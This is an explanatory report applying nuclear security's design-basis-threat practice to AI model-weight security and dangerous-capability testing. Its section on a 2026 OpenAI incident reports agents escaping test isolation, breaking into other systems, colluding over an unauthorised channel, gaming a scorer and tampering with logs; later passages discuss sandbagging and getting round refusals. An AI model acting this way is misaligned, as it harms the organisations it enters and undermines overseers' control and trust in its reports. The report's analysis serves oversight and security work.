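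ARMOR treats the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. "Bayesian" means that the defender is unsure which of several types of attacker will come and gives each type a probability. The calculation therefore still needs some expert judgement. Experts must estimate what each type wants and how likely an attacker is to be of that type, though they no longer have to predict which terminal an attacker will choose.

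Researchers can easily measure how fast such a program solves the game, which matters because the number of possible schedules grows quickly with the number of patrols. Pita and colleagues describe the method it uses as the fastest known. Researchers can also calculate how well a schedule would do against the attackers in the model. It is much harder to establish whether the program prevents real attacks. Terrorists rarely attack any one airport, so Los Angeles would probably go years without an attack even without random patrols.

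### What a game has to assume

The guard's odds of 10/14 are right only if the attacker can learn the odds but not where the guard is today. If he can see the guard from the street before he strikes, he always goes to the other building, and the average loss under the random schedule is 5.7. Against that attacker, the defender should leave the guard at the first building and accept a loss of 4.

A game-theoretic model must also specify the attacker's aim and how much the attacker knows about achieving it. In the committee's models, terrorists choose whatever would do the most damage. DHS objected that terrorists would not always know which options would do so, because a biological attack involves many steps whose results are hard to foresee. Its own scientists could not always predict the consequences, and terrorists have no comparable models. Terrorists' choices depend on the damage they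 expect to do, and the department had no data on those expectations.

The committee defended planning for the worst attack as prudent, because a government that has prepared for the most deaths will do better than it expected if terrorists want something else. The example of the two buildings supports a slightly weaker claim, that the defender will do no worse than expected. Suppose the attacker values the second building at 10 and the first at 4, perhaps because the second is a hated symbol. He attacks the second, and the defender still loses only 2.9.

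Caution can increase the expected loss, though. A defender who knew of this preference could have the guard at the first building just over four days in 14. The attacker would still choose the second building, and the expected loss would fall to about 1.1. But if the defender were wrong and the attacker preferred the first building, the loss would be 7.1. Arvenia's officials were similarly cautious when they kept in their DBT a militia that had never mentioned nuclear material.

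The committee suggested checking such models with red teams, whose members may think of moves that the modellers left out. It added that a red team reveals vulnerabilities but does not directly show which defence is the better investment.

### Putting numbers on AI misuse

AI developers, like those who write a DBT, mostly avoid estimating the probability of an attack. Their capability thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, not how many people would try. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Other researchers have proposed thresholds based on likelihood and harm instead. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very wide range, which makes it hard to set a clear threshold. They recommend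 setting thresholds with a margin of safety and comparing the risk with a suitable base case.

Two projects in 2025 tried to estimate the numbers anyway, and both obtained the threat term from people's judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the French non-profit SaferAI built nine models of cyber attacks. Each has separate estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. Human experts, and AI models imitating experts, made these estimates from an AI model's scores on tests of hacking skill.

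Uplift studies measure only the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it is useful to estimate the number of attempts separately. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 6%. If the number of attempts stays the same, the risk triples, whatever that number is. But people who hear that an attack has become easier may be more willing to try it. If attempts also double, the risk is six times as high, and a laboratory trial would not detect the increase in attempts.

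The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the whole probability at once. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

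Asking experts for a new probability under each policy partly answers the committee's 2008 objection, because they can allow for attackers who respond to the safeguards, for example by switching to an unprotected model. It doesn't make the experts better at guessing what attackers will do. Experience will also be slow to correct them, because 20 years without such an epidemic is likely whether the yearly chance is 0.3% (a 94% probability) or 1.5% (74%).

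## Can the same method protect an AI developer's model weights?

A developer's model weights are in some ways like the uranium in Arvenia's store. They are valuable, and dangerous in the wrong hands. The developer knows where they are, so it can decide who might steal them and design a defence against that thief. Whoever takes the weights escapes any restrictions the developer placed on the model. They can also run it cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, puts the cost of producing about 750 words at under half a cent. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

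### Five classes of attacker

Nevo's team sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class compares an operation to a number of people working for a certain time with a certain budget:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
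| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in OC3.

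To decide what each security level requires, the team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores were for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, much as the IAEA tells officials to ignore a site's existing defences. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use that method. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company worried only about criminals could leave out defences against them.

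A DBT describes attackers in more detail than RAND's scale does. Arvenia's, for example, has separate columns for the militia and the smuggling ring. RAND puts a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. But the gang is skilled and lacks the researcher's access, and the researcher may have little skill, so RAND lists the measures needed against both. Its levels are therefore more like the fixed rules a regulator derives from a representative threat statement, although RAND says they are not a complete standard.

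The table's budgets may also greatly overstate how much new money an operation needs, because a state that already knows of a secret software flaw can use it against another company at little extra cost.

### Where a company needs help

A DBT sets a limit on the threats a nuclear operator is responsible for stopping. RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop each class of attacker, but RAND leaves others to decide which class a developer must be able to stop.

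The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights are mostly kept on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may go near them unsupervised. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

In nuclear terms, a top-priority state operation would be a beyond-DBT attack. An American power company can rely on the US military to fight off a foreign army, but no comparable force can keep a foreign intelligence service out of a company's network. The government would have to help with the company's own defences, for instance by vetting its staff, sharing intelligence and lending it experts to test its security.

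Nobody can calculate P_E against these attackers with any confidence. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about stopping the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

A single P_E would also be less reassuring than it is at a reactor, because hackers who fail can often try again from home, whereas a militia that fails to break in may lose its fighters. If a developer has a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against one company.

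### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Arvenia's operator can detect a slow theft by measuring the uranium and checking its records. This doesn't work for weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a developer has to watch for the copying itself. RAND's measures include logging every sensitive use of the weights and keeping track of all copies, since a thief who finds one forgotten copy on a badly protected computer can bypass every other defence.

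The theft is also permanent. Police might recover stolen uranium before anyone uses it, but a thief may already have copied the weights many times. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The developer therefore has to stop the thief before the copy leaves, and the size of the file helps. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and one SL4 measure is hardware that limits how fast data can flow out. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The limit delays the thief as a vault door would. A security team that noticed the traffic within a week could cut the connection with less than a third of the file copied, which is unlikely to be enough to run the model.

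One megabyte per second would still carry about 170,000 words of English to customers every second. But a developer with more customers, or one whose model produces video, might need 100 megabytes per second, and a thief could then copy all the weights in under six hours. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different companies, since the delay depends on how much data a company's customers need.

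Output limits do little to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new training technique might fit into one conversation. The report, also from RAND, renames the original levels "weight security levels" and adds a parallel set for ideas. Someone who steals an idea still needs computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide a working model immediately.

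Even perfect security for the weights would only delay others from gaining the same capability. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took $100 million of computing would take $12.5 million two years later, even if computers got no cheaper. Locking up nuclear fuel remains useful for longer than locking up weights because enriching uranium is still hard.

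### Insiders and testing

Nuclear planners consider insiders from the start. RAND leaves them out of its first two levels, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3, developers reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and require the rest to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. Some experts said no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

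RAND expects developers to test their defences at every level above the first. SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3, an elite outside team sees the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract the weights.

Testers can use real hacking tools on a developer's live systems and try to remove a dummy file. They don't need the blanks, lasers or second set of guards used in mock attacks on power plants, so they can test far more often than the plants' once every three years. But a hired team cannot imitate 1,000 specialists who spend years and a billion dollars on one target, so stopping the hired team would be weak evidence that a developer had reached SL5.

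### What developers and governments have done since

Some developers have built RAND's levels into their policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was closer to a DBT because it named the attackers it covered, such as criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state operations aimed specifically at the company.

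Each company set its own limit. Companies also rely on different standards, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how other American industries, including nuclear power, enforce security rules, and finds that companies often fall short of the rules when they assess themselves. Defence contractors, for example, had certified their own computer security, but when auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

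The strictest of Mitch and colleagues' four options for AI most resembles nuclear regulation. Developers of high-risk models would have to meet standards designed with state attackers in mind, government testers would try to break in, and a regulator could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the best security and place the heaviest burden on industry. It would also require a new law from Congress. They leave the choice among the four options to policymakers.

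Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted American developers to have the option of SL5, the highest security level, within three years. The group now works with more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The attacker classes may not stay accurate for that long. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers more capable. If a model could do the work of ten professional hackers, one person with $10,000 could run an operation that belonged in OC3 when RAND wrote its definitions. Officials who define attacker classes by headcount and budget would have to revise the figures as models improve.

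### When the model is already inside

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several of its models with their safeguards reduced. The models evaded the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

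OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. About 1,200 agents (copies of models working on their own) were running in separate, supposedly sealed environments, but they communicated through an unauthorised channel (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

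CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had first appeared in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

These agents fit the IAEA's definition of an insider well, except that they are not people. OpenAI had given them access to some of its computers for the test, and they used that access to reach others. They were already past the outer defences, like an employee who starts beyond the critical detection point. An outsider could also exploit an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, much as he might deceive an employee.

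Although the agents were apparently trying to get a good score, a threat statement can include them alongside thieves and saboteurs. Such a statement doesn't require malice, and Arvenia's DBT leaves out motives altogether.

A harder objection to answer is that an agent is part of the developer's equipment, so its escape is an accident and the remedy is to repair the fault. OpenAI partly took this view when it concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, as of security. Unlike a broken pump, however, an agent that meets one barrier may try another, so engineers who gave each barrier a fixed chance of failure would repeat the mistake in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

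Agents therefore belong in the threat statement, but they need their own column because many of the usual measures against insiders don't suit them:

| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Usually one or a few | Possibly more than 1,000 |
| Screening | Background checks | Tests before use |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prison | Nothing comparable |
| Monitoring | Logs, colleagues' suspicions | Logs, the agent's written reasoning |
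| Correction | Retraining or removal | Changes to the model's training, or shutdown |

The number of insiders willing to help a thief matters most where security depends on one insider checking another. Suppose one employee in 100 would help, and two employees must approve any access to the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that both would help is 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that two copies of one model must approve access, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that training has made the model willing to help. Both copies would have the same flaw, so the chance that both would help could be close to 1 in 100.

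Agents don't always act alike, though. A reader's comment on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious. Using models from different sources as checkers could make such differences more likely, but a developer should not count two copies of one model as two independent layers.

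Unlike nuclear operators, developers can test a potential adversary directly. Arvenia's analysts depend on an informer for the militia's plans, but a developer can put an agent in the same situation thousands of times and see what it does. The developer can also measure the agent's hacking skill and update the threat statement before giving each new model access to its systems, instead of waiting 12 to 18 months for a review. But the agent might behave differently in a test, and the July agents tried to manipulate the test.

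OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans to confine agents more tightly, monitor their reasoning, test security automatically and change how it trains models. It also states that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI already had safeguards that could detect it but wasn't using them in its tests of hacking skills, which ran with reduced safeguards. Cotra, one of the investigators, still called the incident a major warning shot, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

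Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. The company asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the behaviour had begun in May. METR, where Cotra works, wants future investigations to establish whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR accepts this could take weeks or months. The NRC can send its own inspectors to a power plant after a security failure, but OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates they could examine.

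## Which of these practices work for testing what an AI model enables people to do?

Strong security around the weights does nothing about a customer who misuses the model through an ordinary account. To learn how far such a person could get, developers test the model itself. Six practices from nuclear security have counterparts in these tests, though developers have adopted some more fully than others:

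| Nuclear practice | Counterpart in AI testing | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of the attacker | Thresholds that name the people a model could help | In use for biology, patchy for cyber attacks |
| Judging attackers without existing defences | Testing the model with its safeguards off | In use |
| Credible combinations of attributes | Giving testers the skill, tools and budget of one attacker | Partly in use |
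| Mock attacks | Laboratory trials and simulated computer networks | In use, but costly and soon out of date |
| Skilled, independent attackers | Thorough testing by people with no stake in the result | Companies set their own rules |
| Regular review and red cells | Repeat tests, revised policies, outside challenge to the threat model | Review in use, outside challenge mostly proposed |

### Naming the attacker

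Company policies describe the attacker in a sentence or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has levels for weapons and for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels in each field. In September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* explains what that level means for cyber attacks.

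| Threshold | Who the model would help | What it would enable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team without a world-class specialist | Designing and using a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
| Google, weapons | Attackers with low to medium resources | Severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
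| Google, cyber | Not specified | High-impact cyber attacks |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | A dangerous new agent, or a model that does all the laboratory work through connected equipment |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not specified | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step |

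Anthropic describes its stronger attacker in the most detail. This attacker is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the test is whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The description still covers only a few of the twenty attributes on the IAEA's list. For example, it leaves out how long the team would keep trying and whether it has help inside a laboratory.

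Fuller, unpublished descriptions may exist. According to METR, OpenAI maintains a threat model for each field, which an internal advisory group approves. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers record the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and distinguish levels of attacker, from novices to organised groups that stay hidden in a network for months. A description with this detail would be much closer to a DBT than the published thresholds are.

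Small changes to such short descriptions can matter a great deal. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. But a model that halved such a team's work without replacing its missing specialist would arguably have crossed the old threshold, and it would not cross the new one. Anthropic's 2025 weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

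Testing against a defined attacker suits biology better than cyber attacks. Someone has to grow a virus by hand, so their training matters. If a model can carry out a cyber attack from start to finish, it hardly matters whether the person directing it is a novice or an expert. Google and OpenAI name no attacker in their cyber capability levels, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

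### Switching the safeguards off

Arvenia's officials had to ignore the vault door when they asked who could steal the reactor's fuel. AI developers follow a similar rule when they test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. The ordinary version may score badly on a dangerous task because it declines to answer, but attackers with few resources can often get around refusals with a cleverly worded request or cheap retraining. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a common good practice to keep versions that rarely refuse solely for assessment. Google likewise defines its critical levels by what a model could do without further safeguards.

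This rule is one of the best fits between the two fields because the reason for it is the same in both. If testers took the model's refusals into account, they might conclude that the model was harmless and needed no safeguards. The developer could then relax the refusals to please customers, just as Arvenia's operator might have removed the door.

AI developers also have to decide which other tools to include in the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. If each developer instead compared its new model with the models already on sale, the reported uplift could miss the cumulative increase. For example, if each generation raised a novice's chance of success by ten percentage points, the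 chance would rise by 50 points over five generations, but developers could accurately report an uplift of only ten points each time.

Other companies' models still count when a developer decides how to respond to a test result. Google may judge a release acceptable partly because a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision in which such a comparison plays a major part. Anthropic argues that one company stopping alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. The IAEA's method also separates describing the attacker from deciding policy, so it is sound to consider rivals' models at the decision stage, after the test. The danger is that every developer can cite the others' models as a reason not to stop.

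Tests of AI models still have to include some defences. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* has a running example in which one possible threshold is malicious code that standard security software would probably miss. A nuclear operator builds its site's defences, so it can sensibly choose them after describing the attacker, but an AI developer cannot rebuild every company's network and has to take the protection that most companies have as given. If that protection improves or weakens, the threshold changes too.

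### Attackers who could exist

The IAEA told officials not to combine the worst features of different groups, and Google applies the same reasoning to the security of its model weights. The people who would gain most from a model's help with a weapon have low to medium resources, and Google considers them unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt to steal the weights. People with the resources to steal the model would need it less. Google therefore recommends only moderate security for a model that could give this kind of help.

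The weakness in this argument is that a skilled thief could publish the weights, and a novice could then download them. Arvenia faced the same problem when its militia might have hired its smugglers. Google accepts that a leak could be very damaging, but still does not ask for security against the strongest thieves.

Credible combinations matter most in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers can word their requests carefully, connect the model to other software, let it run longer or retrain it on examples. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would. A novice relies on free tools and published tricks, while a state might retrain a stolen model on its own secret data. A test that gave a novice the state's methods would therefore not represent any real attacker.

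Testers have reason to err toward assuming a more skilled adversary, because a novice can copy an expert's method for getting more from a model as soon as someone posts it online. A militia can't acquire combat experience that way, so a description of a novice's methods goes out of date faster than a description of a militia's.

### From an attacker to a pass mark

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable cyber harm. The developer first specifies an attacker, a method and a target, then chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills as the real attack, and measures how well the attacker does on them with the model's help. The model fails if it raises that attacker to the level of the next, more skilled class. The paper proposes this method and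 reports no test of a real model.

An invented case shows how an IAEA-style table could supply the first step. A developer in Arvenia wants to know whether its new model would let a programmer with no security training shut down a company's office network:

| Attribute | Outsider | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop the company's work | Stop the company's work |
| Number | 1 | 1 |
| Level of funding | Low | Low |
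| Time available | One week | One week |
| Insider support | None | Has an ordinary staff account |
| Pathway | From the internet | From inside the network |
| Knowledge of the layout | None | Some |
| Technical skills | Writes ordinary software | Writes ordinary software |
| Security training | None | None |
| Software tools | Free public tools | Free public tools, tools available at work |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | No | No |
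| Persistence | Tries repeatedly | Gives up if noticed |
| Use of the model | Ordinary account, published ways around refusals | Ordinary account, published ways around refusals |

The last row is not in the IAEA's table. A DBT can leave the target to the site, but the developer has to specify one, and chooses an office network with ordinary commercial security software.

For the outsider, the testers build practice networks of this kind, cut off from the real internet. They recruit 60 programmers who match the description and give each one week, one network and a version of the model that rarely refuses. A second group works without the model, to show how much of any success is due to it. To measure the next class of attacker, the testers ask 40 junior security specialists to try the same networks without the model, and 16 (40%) succeed.

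The developer sets the pass mark before the test begins. It subtracts ten percentage points from the specialists' 40%, because people will find better ways to use the model after release. It then requires 95% confidence that the programmers' true success rate is below 30%. With 60 programmers, at most 11 may succeed. A model that raised their true success rate to 30% would have a 3% chance of passing, while one that left it at 10% would have a 98% chance.

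The calculation is flawed because only 40 specialists took part. Their true success rate could be as low as 25%, which would put the developer's 30% limit above the level it was meant to stay below. Testing 200 specialists would narrow the range to roughly 33% to 47%. Goemans and colleagues stress that such thresholds require accurate measurements of how unaided people perform, and that study participants may be less determined than real attackers.

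The pass mark also doesn't account for the number of attackers. If Arvenia has 1,000 junior specialists and 100,000 programmers, a model that brought the programmers only halfway to the specialists' level would create a much larger number of capable attackers than the country has now. Goemans and colleagues list the number and frequency of attacks among the things their approach does not yet cover.

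The developer needs a different test for the employee. He already has an account and knows something about the network, so the model's skill at researching a target from outside is little help to him. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* reaches the same conclusion about insiders at critical infrastructure, and focuses on moving from one machine to another without being noticed. A model could pass the test for an outsider but fail the one for an employee. The table is useful because it requires the developer to state which of the two it has tested.

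### Three kinds of assessment

Few developers could afford to run the Arvenian test for every model. Using the Frontier Model Forum's three kinds of assessment, they can start with a cheaper test.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. It has no close nuclear equivalent, since an inspector would not approve a power plant because it resembled another one. The danger is that small gains add up across releases. If a developer accepts a three-point gain over the previous model at each of ten releases, the last model is 30 points ahead of the only one anybody examined closely. Some developers therefore decide in advance how large a gain, or how long a gap since the last full assessment, will trigger another.

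A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model supplies a particular skill that attackers lack, much as a security test might check a single door. Testers often use expert performance as the threshold for danger. If a novice with the model still does far worse than someone with a PhD in virology, they conclude that the obstacle remains. This assumes only near-expert attackers are dangerous. The specialists who advise the testers may also have picked the wrong obstacle, and an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for practical details, even if neither model supplied the missing skill on its own.

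A threat simulation is the counterpart of a mock attack. It covers a large part of an attack, so nobody has to guess which step is hardest. The Forum calls it the most direct widely available measure of risk, but warns that the organisers make the task somewhat easier by giving participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

### What live tests have measured

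Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, using models from mid-2025. It is the closest equivalent in biology to a force-on-force exercise. About four of the participants with access to a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of those who had only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. If a model had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The result is good evidence that models of that generation did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Whether they helped a talented few is the more important question when one success could start an epidemic, and the trial provides only weak evidence about that.

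An organiser would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect such a doubling four times out of five. The developer would probably have released a better model by the time that many novices had finished their laboratory work. The Forum suggests running these trials occasionally to measure the general danger, and using cheaper tests to compare each new model with those in the trials.

Cyber tests avoid much of this problem because testers can run an AI agent hundreds of times without recruiting anyone. Many use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score, but each covers only part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

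A long chain of steps can make progress look sudden. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability, and one failure ends the attack:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

The chance of a complete attack would have risen fifteenfold, but someone who tested single steps would see only an improvement from 90% to 98%, which might seem modest. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a step or find a way around it, but they show why a developer should test the whole sequence and repeat the test with every new model.

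A cyber range is still easier to attack than a real company if nobody defends it. In a force-on-force exercise, guards fight back, so a comparable range would need a security team that notices and reacts to the attack. An agent that succeeds without that opposition might fail against an alert defender. Because an undefended range is easier, failure on it is stronger evidence that the agent is weak, provided that the testers used the agent well.

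### The counterpart of rubber guns

An American power plant proved little about its security by defeating untrained mock attackers who carried rubber guns. Testers who use an AI model badly get similarly false reassurance about what it enables people to do. Goemans and colleagues call this failure to draw out a model's abilities under-elicitation.

Making too few attempts can cause testers to greatly underestimate what a model enables people to do. If an agent breaks into a practice system in 10% of attempts, testers who try once will probably see it fail and report that it can't break in. An attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

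Goemans and colleagues propose that testers keep improving their methods until further work brings little gain, and that outsiders review the records. They accept that a state may still have better material than any tester, such as a private collection of software flaws on which to train the model. To compensate, they suggest lowering the score a model must stay under to pass. Google also concedes that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities.

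Nobody has found a good rule for how much effort is enough. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set aside 1% of computing for elicitation and required a sixfold safety margin. In 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a general duty to match the effort expected of attackers, saying that specific methods quickly go out of date and the science could not support a precise margin. In its current policy, it promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. The NRC has similarly proposed dropping its minimum of ten armed responders. A fixed number fits some cases badly, but an outsider can check whether a company has met it. In December 2025, METR counted only seven of twelve company policies that dealt with elicitation.

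A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mock attackers at a power plant have little reason to lose deliberately, unless a company like Wackenhut employs both them and the guards. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scoring system, though to raise their score rather than lower it. One remedy is to retrain a model on examples of the dangerous task, which should make it hard for a hidden skill to stay hidden. This can fail if the examples are poor.

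### Who runs the tests

A tester's independence matters as well as skill. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it. This helps, but both groups still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

Anthropic goes somewhat further by planning outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Reviewers may not hold a financial interest in the company, and their organisation's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their criticisms. Such a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold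 for automating AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need.

These conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those that let Wackenhut stage mock attacks on plants it also guarded. But the reviewers examine the company's reasoning and evidence. They don't choose the target, plan the attack or supply the attackers, as the NRC and its military advisers have done at power plants. This is closer to the NRC's plan for after 2028, when it will watch exercises that each plant runs itself. Nobody has yet shown that such a review catches a test in which the developer failed to bring out everything the model could do, because that failure would not show in a well-written report.

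### Review and challenge

AI developers review their assumptions more often than nuclear regulators do. Google reconsiders its framework at least once a year, while the IAEA suggests reviewing a DBT every 12 to 18 months. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It also publishes a log of what it changed and often why. In its 2021 guide, the IAEA does not ask for such a record when officials adjust a DBT for policy reasons.

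Test results also need an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating them as valid for a limited time because people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. A result that was correct in March may be wrong by September even though the model has not changed. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it could reach a critical level between full assessments. Arvenia's officials similarly left a margin when they assumed 15 attackers after finding evidence of 12.

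Anthropic has even acted on a capability it had not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Outsiders have no agreed test for whether Anthropic's expectation is reasonable, as was the case when Arvenia's analysts credited the militia with a skill it had never used.

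A drawback of frequent revision is that a developer can change a threshold as its models approach it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra neared the Critical cyber level. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI wanted an easier standard. A serious incident should bring a review forward, and OpenAI later placed Astra at the Critical level under the framework it already had. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* sensibly suggests settling the threshold while designing the test and keeping arguments about it out of the final assessment.

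Of these practices, developers have copied the red cell least. Anthropic asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses in a draft Risk Report, and OpenAI's advisory group reviews its threat models. Both groups start from the company's own assumptions about the attacker. Goemans and colleagues propose that outsiders also validate the choice of threat models, preferably with help from government cyber agencies that know about undisclosed attack methods.

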